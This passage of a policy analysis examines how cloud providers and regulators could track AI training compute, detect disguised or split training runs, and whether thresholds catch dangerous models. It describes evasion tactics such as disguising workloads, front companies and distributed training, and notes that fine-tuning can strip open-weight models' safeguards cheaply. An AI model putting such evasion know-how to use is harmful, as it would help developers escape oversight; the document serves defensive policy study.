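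Misreading "utilisation" can cause a bigger mistake. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* puts it near 80% for training, but that figure describes the chips' electrical load. A provider that put 80% into the formula would get 6.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the estimate at 40%. The assumed peak speed also changes the total. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak of only about 630 trillion operations a second per chip instead of 990 trillion. A law would have to specify the formula, or two honest providers could report very different totals for the same job.

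A customer's total computing use is only an upper limit on the size of any single training run. To find the size of one run, the provider has to work out which chips were working together. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider also record the rate of use, in case the customer did part of the training elsewhere.

### How well the methods have worked

Huawei Cloud has been separating customers' jobs in this way since October 2024, on a working platform with hundreds of users, to find out why training runs slow down. Customers did not want to share their settings, so Jiang and colleagues used network switches' records of which machine sent data to which, when and how much.

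Their software first puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. The sizes of the transfers show how the customer has divided the work. Chips that hold different layers of the model pass along small, uniform packets of results, while chips that hold copies of the same part exchange much larger amounts at the end of each step. The software correctly identified every training job, and how the customer had divided it, from one minute of traffic.

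This is the best evidence that a commercial provider can follow large jobs without seeing any code. But the platform was only for training language models, so the software never had to distinguish training from inference.

Earlier researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort from labelled examples, to identify types of computing job. Heim and colleagues report that these classifiers reached 95% accuracy on records from an MIT supercomputer. They doubted the classifiers would be as accurate on a commercial cloud, where software and hardware vary more, and thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator.

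Rahman and Tajdari have since done better with nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, covering training, inference and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings. It mislabelled about 3% of the other jobs as training. If a provider tested one job from each of 2,000 large customers and none of those jobs was training, it would have about 60 false alarms, a manageable number to investigate.

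No run used more than eight chips, whereas a 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200. The classifier also depended on being trained on similar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data-centre chip and tested it on another, it was consistently more than 90% accurate, but versions trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre ones. Providers would therefore have to collect new training examples as they bought new generations of chips.

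A rented chip's own readings are fairly trustworthy if the provider runs the underlying system. Readings from a company training on its own chips are much less trustworthy, because the company could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update, when the chip's power draw drops briefly, probably because this step depends more on memory speed than on calculation. The experiment used only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

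A meter on a building's main supply would be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one and caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The rhythm of a real run's power use drifts as chips heat up or slow down. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% of those that drifted slightly, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a signal as it drifts.

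At a 1% false-alarm rate, a meter that judged each five-minute period separately would raise about three false alarms a day at every data centre, because a day has 288 such periods. Combining a whole day's readings helps a great deal. The simulation also gave one job 90% of the computing load's peak power, which suits a company's private training cluster better than a cloud with hundreds of customers. A cloud provider already has more detailed readings, so the building meter would be most useful to a regulator that did not trust the provider.

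Each of these tests leaves out something a large cloud would face. Huawei's test covered real jobs on a large platform but no inference, while the experiments that included inference were small or simulated. All three classifiers are designed to detect training in general, so none would help a data centre decide whether a Chinese customer is running a recommender system, which the November 2026 rule exempts, or a language model, which it does not.

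### When training looks like inference

Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart. Developers now do much of their training by having a model write many answers to a problem, grading the answers automatically, and adjusting the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the chips' time. A provider might see long stretches of apparently ordinary inference, interrupted by short bursts of training.

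Ansari warns that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for regulation as models gain more of their ability from inference and fine-tuning. The recent experiments provide little evidence on this problem, because neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list this kind of training among the ordinary jobs they recorded.

The running total of operations does not have this weakness, but it also flags companies that only serve a popular model. If there were few very large customers, a regulator could accept that and question all of them.

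### Disguise and encryption

A customer can also disguise training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The fourth evaded it more often until they added a rule to detect the optimiser update.

Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of the runs. In small trials, a developer using that disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same were true of a $190 million run, it would cost between $370 million and $700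 million. The extra cost would deter far fewer people from disguising a run of 10^23 operations, which costs about $190,000 without the disguise.

These results are encouraging for large runs, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a developer with a lot of money at stake might find better ones. Reliable classification also matters for catching customers who split a run between providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2025) argues that such splitting is probably detectable.

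Confidential computing is a more ordinary obstacle. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do data-centre processors from Intel and AMD, and by 2024 cloud companies were increasingly offering it to customers. Customers have good reasons to want confidential computing, including protecting a valuable model from theft.

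Encryption makes little difference to the methods described so far, because it does not hide how many chips a customer rents or how much electricity they use. But it does prevent the provider from reading the customer's code and data, which is the only way the provider could tell what a model is for.

A provider cannot recognise a dangerous model from bills, network traffic and power readings alone. These could be identical for two companies that each train a model of the same design on 3,200 chips for 90 days, even if one uses ordinary web pages and the other adds a large collection of research on pathogens. The provider could report that both had done a large training run, and a regulator would then have to ask the companies what they had trained and how they had tested it. Whether the size of a run justifies asking is a separate question.

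### What a customer could prove

Confidential computing could also help a customer show what it has done. The customer would run an agreed program inside the protected area, and the processor would sign a statement identifying the program and its result. The provider or a regulator could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular score, or that it did not train on a particular dataset.

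In 2024 nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use, and proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method for verifying training data, but it still required the developer to share sensitive data with whoever was checking.

A customer could also prove only the harmless part of its work. Suppose it rented 7 million H100 hours, enough for 10^25 operations, and proved that it used 5 million of those hours on small models. The other 2 million hours would be enough for a run of about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. To show that it had not done a large run, the customer would have to account for nearly all of its chip time. Ansari describes a proposed chip design that would support this kind of proof by tracking every operation, but the design is at an early stage.

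For now, the simplest way for customers to prove what they are running is to let someone inspect it. A company might refuse to show its code to a cloud provider that also builds AI models, but agree to show it to an independent auditor. Academics using public machines have less to protect, and Bristol's terms already allow the university to ask users about their software and data.

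## Splitting purchases across providers

A provider can measure only what customers do on its own machines, so a developer can try to stay under a compute threshold by splitting its purchases across several providers, a tactic called structuring. Whether this works depends on how the developer divides the work and who can link the separate purchases.

### Four ways to divide a run

The simplest way to split a training run is over time. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model in case the hardware fails, so a second job can continue where the first one ended. A provider would miss this if it judged each job separately or reset its count every month. Egan and Heim's running total already covers this because it adds up all of a customer's work. But a total that never resets will eventually flag every steady customer, so a sensible rule might count only the last 18 months or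 so, which is longer than developers normally spend on a run.

A developer can also open several accounts with one provider. The provider then has all the evidence linking them and only needs to check it. The accounts may share a payment card, a beneficial owner or staff login IP addresses. If machines in different accounts are training one model at the same time, they also have to exchange data over the provider's network. Huawei Cloud's software already groups chips by the data that passes between them, and the same approach could probably work across accounts.

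Splitting purchases across several providers is harder to detect. Each provider sees an ordinary customer of moderate size, and perhaps some traffic to an outside address that it has no reason to recognise, so none of them can work out the customer's total purchases alone.

Resellers can hide a split purchase or expose it. A reseller that supplies one developer from five data centres can see the developer's total purchase in its invoices. If the developer instead buys from five resellers that all rent from the same data centre, the centre's operator may notice five groups of machines exchanging data but knows only the resellers' names. To fix this, a rule could require resellers to tell the operator the identity of any customer above a certain size.

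### One run, ten providers

Suppose a developer spreads a run of 10^25 operations evenly over ten providers, and the law makes each provider report any customer that reaches 2 × 10^24. Each provider supplies

10^25 ÷ 10 = 10^24 operations,

which is half the reporting line, so none of them reports anything. If the run takes 90 days, each provider rents out about 320 H100s and earns about $1.9 million. Under Egan and Heim's scheme the first warning, at 50% of the line, would arrive on the last day.

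A pooled record of all ten providers' customers contains all 10^25 operations, five times the reporting threshold. Whether anyone notices the total depends on how the ten customers identified themselves.

| How the customers appear | What the pooled record shows |
|---|---|
| One company using its own name ten times | One customer with 10^25 operations |
| Ten subsidiaries that name the same beneficial owner | Ten customers with 10^24 each, or 10^25 once someone groups them by owner |
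| Ten front companies with ten different named owners | Ten unrelated customers, all below the line |

The last row is the difficult one, and pooling alone does nothing about it. But an investigator doesn't have to connect all ten companies. Any two of them together reach the reporting line, and ten companies make 45 possible pairs. If an investigator had a 2% chance of connecting any given pair, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one connection would be

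1 − 0.98^45 ≈ 60%.

The chances would not be fully independent, since a lawyer who hides one owner well would probably hide the others well too. Still, an investigator needs to find only one shared director, address or source of money to link the purchases, so the developer has to avoid them all.

The developer's bank may see more of the split purchase than any provider does. If one parent company funds all ten fronts, its bank can see ten similar payments going out, though it doesn't know how many operations they buy.

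### Ways to add up the pieces

If the government lowered the reporting line to 10^24, all ten customers in the example would reach it, but the developer could respond by using twenty providers. At 10^23, the developer would need more than a hundred, which is probably more than anyone could manage discreetly. That line would also cover any customer spending about $190,000, and most of those customers are harmless.

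A low threshold is more useful for keeping records than for starting investigations. Providers could report the total for every customer above 10^23 operations, and customers would be investigated only if the combined total for one owner passed 10^25. This would produce many records but few investigations.

The records then have to match, and a shared customer identifier would help, because one provider may list "Smith AI Ltd" and another "Smith Artificial Intelligence Limited". Companies that trade on financial markets already use a standard 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, and providers could require it from large customers. The code would reliably identify each company, but one buyer could use several front companies, each with its own code, so providers would also need to record an identifier for the beneficial owner.

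A government register would let one office add up each large customer's purchases across providers. Each provider would report its large customers' identities, owners and total use, and no provider would see another's list. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes a government-run information-sharing programme as a way to stop a malicious developer from splitting a training run between cloud companies. The register would be a valuable target for spies, and it would cover only providers that the government could regulate.

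*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing each customer's cumulative compute using cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage measurements. It concludes that cloud companies would probably need a platform for sharing information, modelled on banking, to make these audits work. The audits are meant for export control, but a safety regulator would need the same total for each customer.

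Another, cheaper measure is to require large customers to declare what computing power they rent from other providers. A dishonest developer would lie, but lying would be an offence, and prosecutors could prove it from invoices. The law would also have to ban structuring (splitting purchases to avoid screening), as American banking law does for cash transactions. Otherwise a developer could declare the split purchases without breaking any rule.

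### Matching customer lists without revealing them

Providers could use a technique called private set intersection to find shared customers without showing each other their lists. Web browsers use versions of it to check whether a saved password appears in a list of stolen ones.

The obvious method is to scramble each customer's identifier with a one-way formula, called a hash, and compare the results. This gives customer lists little protection, because company numbers are public. A curious provider could hash every number on the register and see which results appeared in a rival's list.

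Private set intersection prevents this by having each provider add a secret. Suppose a formula turns a customer's identifier into a large number x. Provider A raises x to a secret power a, and provider B raises it to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret to what it has received:

(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a = x^(ab).

If both providers have the same customer, they end up with the same number for that customer. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically recover x from x^a without knowing the secret exponent a, so customers that appear on only one list stay hidden.

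With ten providers, each identifier would pass through all ten, in any order, and each provider would raise it to its own secret power. A neutral office would receive the final codes with their numbers of operations and add up the total for each code. In the example, if all ten customers had named the same owner, one code would total 10^25 operations. The office would then ask the providers to identify the customer behind that code and would learn no other names.

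The method compares identifiers exactly, so a single wrong digit produces an unrelated code. It also cannot connect owners whom the providers have recorded as different people. Cryptography protects the privacy of honest customers but doesn't improve the identity checks.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes rival cloud companies cautious about discussing customers with each other. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or divide up the market, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement or as harmful in itself. European law is similar. A list of who buys how much computing power, and from whom, would be very useful to a provider that wanted to avoid undercutting its rivals. The risk of collusion is greater when there are few sellers. If the providers also agreed to refuse a customer, the customer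 could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

Private matching reduces the risk because providers learn nothing about each other's ordinary customers. A legal duty to report to a government office reduces it further, because each company is then obeying the law rather than making an agreement with the others.

Cloud companies would want explicit legal protection before sharing information voluntarily. Banks have this protection under Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites. It lets them share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without liability. Section 314(b) does not cover cloud companies, and training a large model is not a crime, so Congress would have to write a new provision that specifies the purpose of the sharing.

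### A method for detecting splits

The most detailed argument that a regulator could catch a split run comes from Seferis and Fist, who presented *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* at the AAAI conference in 2026. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those providers can record each job's size, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's data.
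- They can identify their customers.
- They can report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using codes instead of names if necessary.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The fifth assumption defines success as stretching a secret training run to three years or more, not making it impossible. Seferis and Fist consider this delay enough because by then the leading models will have advanced further and society will have had time to react.

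Their method first sorts jobs. Any job that the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the provider checks whether the total operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines exceed set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, one that exceeds only some is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is cleared. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold because the job may be part of a larger one. They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

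The second stage takes one customer's suspicious jobs and looks at every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. The customer goes forward for inspection if any total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined work is fast enough to finish a frontier model in under three or four years.

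The speed limit turns out to be a strong test. To complete 10^25 operations in three years, a developer has to average

10^25 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 operations a second.

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 260 of them reach the limit. Each of the ten customers in the example had 320, so each provider would have flagged its own customer without sharing any information. But providers would also flag every chatbot company with 260 busy H100s, and a developer could get below the limit again by using more providers.

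Seferis and Fist consider three ways to evade the method:

| Evasion | Their argument | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Running the pieces one after another | The total and the average speed are the same as for a single job | The method detects it |
| Running the pieces at the same time in different places | The pieces have to exchange a lot of data, at regular intervals | The method detects it unless the pieces hardly communicate |
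| Disguising the job | A customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs | The method flags it as potentially training |

Seferis and Fist reached these conclusions by reasoning, without running the method on real or simulated jobs. They acknowledge that the public data on cloud workloads does not represent frontier training.

Their reasoning about disguise and about consecutive jobs at a single provider is convincing, but two of the assumptions are weaker. The count of fewer than ten providers applies to companies that can host a whole frontier run, but a developer who splits the run needs only companies that can host a piece of it. Many more providers can supply 320 chips than 3,200. Transformer's article has the same weakness when it reports that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training. Its sources, the researchers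 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, conclude that the list of companies to monitor is short, which is true of the owners but less clearly true of everyone who rents out chips.

The assumption about identity matters even more, because the second stage starts with a customer's identity and searches only that customer's jobs. If ten front companies operate under separate identities, the search runs ten times and never compares one company's jobs with another's. A regulator could instead search for data passing between different customers' jobs, but this would reveal the connection only if training in separate places still produces noticeable traffic.

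### Training in separate places

Until recently, splitting a training run between sites required sending a lot of data between them, because groups of chips that each held a copy of the model had to combine their results after every step.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and combining the results over the internet takes 60. The chips then work for 4 seconds in every 64, or about 6% of the time, but the customer pays for all of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 in this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

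Low-communication methods let each copy train alone for much longer before the copies combine their results. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. If the copies in the illustration combine their results every 500 steps, they work for 2,000 seconds and then wait for 60, so the chips are busy 97% of the time. Developers can also compress the results before sending them.

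Despite the savings, training the copies separately uses computing power less efficiently, because they diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third, and that the loss grows with the number of copies. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies, it estimates that a developer would need six times as many operations for the same result.

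Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their chips with no one in overall control. A developer who secretly splits a run across other companies' data centres is doing distributed training.

As of May 2026, the largest completed training run over the internet was decentralised. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained by participants who did not need anyone's approval to join. About 20 took part at a time, each with eight B200s, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), which describes the model as comparable to a standard one from 2023 or 2024. By Rahman's figures, the run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about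 5% of 10^25 and roughly half of what each provider supplied in the example.

A later project had a bigger model but did much less training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports spreading a model with 100 billion parameters over 48 chips rented from several providers in five American data centres. The team stopped after about two days to save money, by which time the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens (fragments of text), using less than 10^21 operations. While training, it ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

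Epoch AI found that the computing power used in decentralised training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but from a base about 1,000 times smaller. It thought decentralised runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips. This forecast offers little reassurance about split purchases, because a rich developer can rent the chips.

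Compression matters as much as speed for detection. The Covenant team reduced the size of each update by a factor of more than 146. If every parameter would otherwise need four bytes, an update for the whole model shrinks from about 290 gigabytes to 2, the size of a film. Seferis and Fist had argued that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a detectable amount of data for a frontier model. A provider that watches a particular customer closely may still be able to detect it, but the traffic no longer stands out by its size.

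They also expected a training job to exchange no data with the outside world, which would make any such traffic suspicious. That expectation is becoming less accurate for ordinary commercial reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) promotes a newer version of DiLoCo as a way to use spare chips wherever they are and to mix different generations of hardware. As it becomes more common for honest companies to train across several sites, a regulator can conclude less from the traffic between them.

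Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded answers, is even easier to split across providers. Kryś and colleagues explain that a model may generate answers a thousand times for each update to its parameters, so the sites seldom need to synchronise. A provider hosting only the chips that generate the answers would have no training to detect.

### Two less optimistic assessments

Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods make it "significantly more feasible" to split a training run between providers, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. In one internet training run from 2024, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. They think a provider might detect a split from how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not easily unless providers share information, and customers could probably mask the pattern. They also think work on customer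 checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to keep up. Ansari adds that workload classification becomes less accurate when a customer distributes training across providers.

In a 2026 ICML paper on distributed training, Rahman finds that a rich developer could avoid cluster registration. In the simulation behind this finding, the hardware costs about $31 million for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for one above California's threshold of 10^26. Ten times the computing power costs more than a hundred times as much because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any real experiment, and Rahman considers the exact figures above 10^26 especially uncertain.

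His result weakens the case for customer checks less than it might seem, because the developer he describes owns the chips and keeps them in unregistered buildings. Someone who rents has a provider at every site, with invoices, login records and power readings. An investigator can go back to those records later, even if they are scattered.

Rahman's assessment of countermeasures is also useful for rented chips. He rates monitoring internet traffic as almost worthless, since a household connection could carry the data from a split run and most traffic is encrypted. He rates whistleblower programmes much higher against private developers, though not against governments. They cost little, and a split run takes more people to arrange than a run in one place, so more people could report it. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting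 penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would apply this model to breaches of chip export controls. A safety scheme would need a separate reward for reporting unauthorised training.

Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections, because evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes the same argument. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employs Rahman and wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.) However, some newer training methods can continue when a site drops out, so Rahman wants inspectors to act at all the suspected sites at once. Compute providers should also act together. If one of the ten closes its customer's account, the developer may lose a tenth of its chips and learn that somebody is suspicious.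 The office that adds up the records should therefore coordinate the providers' response.

### Which splits a customer check would stop

A customer check should stop a developer from splitting a run over time or between accounts at one provider, as long as the provider adds up use by beneficial owner and the developer has not hidden that owner. Checks within one provider need no cooperation from competitors and no new technology. Once providers report to a common register, customer checks should also stop a company from splitting a run between providers under its own name. Many companies that use several providers will have innocent reasons, such as a shortage of chips at their preferred provider, and a phone call may be enough to establish this.

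Front companies at several providers are harder to stop, but pooled records make them more expensive. The developer has to set up and fund each company separately, keep the staff quiet, and accept slower training. At the 65% speed Cruz reports, a $19 million run would cost about $29 million. Rahman estimates that spreading a run of this size over ordinary internet connections would roughly triple its cost, to about $57 million. Nobody has measured the added cost on a real run of 10^25 operations. A company that only wanted to avoid paperwork is unlikely to pay that much, but a government or a very determined developer might.

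A check at each provider misses even a clumsy split unless the providers pool their records. Pooled checks still miss front companies whose owners nobody can connect, and any part of the run that takes place outside the pool. A developer might rent half its chips from providers in a country that has not joined, or use its own chips for most of the work and rent the rest. In the example, if only four of the ten providers belonged to the pool, the register would show 4 × 10^24 operations for a customer that gave its real name. That exceeds a reporting line of 2 × 10^24, but an official who looked only for totals above 10^25 would not notice it.

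## Which dangerous training a compute threshold would catch

Even a perfect record of every customer's compute would improve safety only if the dangerous models took a lot of compute to train. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now get far more capability from each operation. Some harmful models have never needed much compute.

### Why regulators count operations

Nobody can test a model before its developer has trained it, but a compute provider may know months ahead how many chips a customer has booked. Ansari adds that large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict access to chips. Algorithms are harder to restrict because people can email them abroad.

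Compute is also a fair guide to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. The first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then took three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training method, and fitted the formula

capability = k × ln(operations) + b,

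where k shows how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39

to a model's score, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

That relationship is good enough for initial screening. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), on which Heim worked, recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments. The results would help decide which precautions the developer should take.

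### How a fixed threshold becomes outdated

The b in the formula keeps rising as developers find better methods. Among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, at the October 2026 price of an H100.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100 chip-hours | Cost | Thresholds the run would reach |
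|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 70 million | $190 million | 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 million | $32 million | 10^25 and 10^23 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $5.3 million | 10^23 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 320,000 | $890,000 | 10^23 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 54,000 | $150,000 | None |

At this rate, setting a threshold ten times lower buys officials about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier forecast that the cost of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips.

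The 10^25-operation threshold works poorly under most of these estimates. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by more than about 3.2-fold a year, then within two years a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched by one trained with fewer than 10^25.

More recent evidence suggests that progress may have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen code. Since early 2026, loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute can also reduce loss, so this does not give a new rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a reason to doubt that the sixfold estimate is too high.

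The last rows of the table may still be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but improves a run of 10^20 by only a tenth. The compute a run needs may therefore fall more slowly once the run has become small.

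### Four kinds of training

The next table tests the thresholds on four kinds of training that might worry a safety regulator. It counts only the training run itself.

| What the customer is training | Estimated operations | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model | Often below 10^26; perhaps 3 × 10^26 for the largest | Only the largest | Probably | Yes |
| A model matching last year's frontier | 1.7 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
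| A specialised biology model | 3 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^24 | No | No | Only the largest |
| A downloaded model, to remove its safeguards | About 4 × 10^17 | No | No | No |

The first row would have looked different in 2023, when Heim and Egan expected a threshold of 10^26 to cover the next generation of models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, and that the news is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

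Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still be above the line. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next big model. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

A running total like Egan and Heim's would catch more than a threshold for single runs, because it includes trials and revisions. A company that trained one model with 5 × 10^25 operations would probably reach 10^26 in total. The provider would then know that the customer was doing a lot of AI work, but not which of its models deserved attention.

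Regulators already know about developers such as Anthropic, so a customer check is more useful for finding developers they have never heard of. Those developers are more likely to be catching up with the frontier than advancing it.

At the sixfold rate, such a developer would need 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 a year earlier. Nesov's figures give a higher estimate of about 10^26 operations to copy Fable 5.0, assuming that the original took 3 × 10^26 and that the methods discovered since are three times as efficient. A threshold of 10^25 would catch the developer on either estimate, at least for the first year.

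The threshold that Egan and Heim first suggested, roughly the level of GPT-4, would have missed DeepSeek's V3, which did better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 came out 21 months later and took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or about 4 × 10^24 operations.

A developer can save more compute by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, so the sixfold rate does not account for these savings. Ansari lists distillation as one way around a compute threshold.

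Whether a year's delay matters depends on the rule's purpose. Export controls can succeed by keeping a rival a year behind. The same delay may not be enough for a safety rule, because a model that could help someone release a pathogen is just as dangerous a year later unless society has used the time to improve its defences. By then, many more people can also afford to train one.

### Small models that could do harm

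Specialised biology models need much less compute. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from DNA instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total was about

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

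That is more than 20 times the 10^23 threshold but less than a quarter of 10^25. AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system behind a Nobel Prize, took only about 3 × 10^21 operations, which would cost roughly $6,000 on rented H100s.

Scientists built both models for legitimate research, and Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Even so, in 2025 researchers used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A virus that could spread between people would be much harder to design and test, but the experiment shows that a model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can produce a genome that works in the laboratory.

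Some misuse needs so little model training that no compute threshold would catch it. In 2022, for example, the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took software that normally steers away from toxic molecules and set it to seek them out. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The company made none of them, and making them would have been the hard part for a criminal.

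President Biden's executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it. A compute provider would struggle to apply such a rule, because it cannot see what data its customers use. It would have to ask everyone above 10^23 whether they were working on biology, and trust the answers.

The hardest case for any threshold is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can train the refusals away with a small set of examples. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens of examples, the same formula gives

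6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 ≈ 4.2 × 10^17 operations.

One H100 could remove a model's safeguards in about 20 minutes, for around a dollar. This estimate is close to what Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a safety group, achieved in 2024, when he removed the safeguards from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in half an hour on one chip. A threshold of 10^23 operations would miss this kind of training because it is more than 200,000 times the computation needed. Many people could also do it on a computer at home, with no provider to check them.

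If a law counted the original training run as part of the user's total, every student who adjusted a large open model would exceed 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidance avoids this by treating someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

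Removing safeguards mostly exposes capabilities a model already has. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. A dangerous open-weight model therefore has to be stopped before its developer publishes it, and a customer check helps only if the original training run was large enough to trigger one.

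### Lowering the threshold

Officials could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^23 in just under four years.

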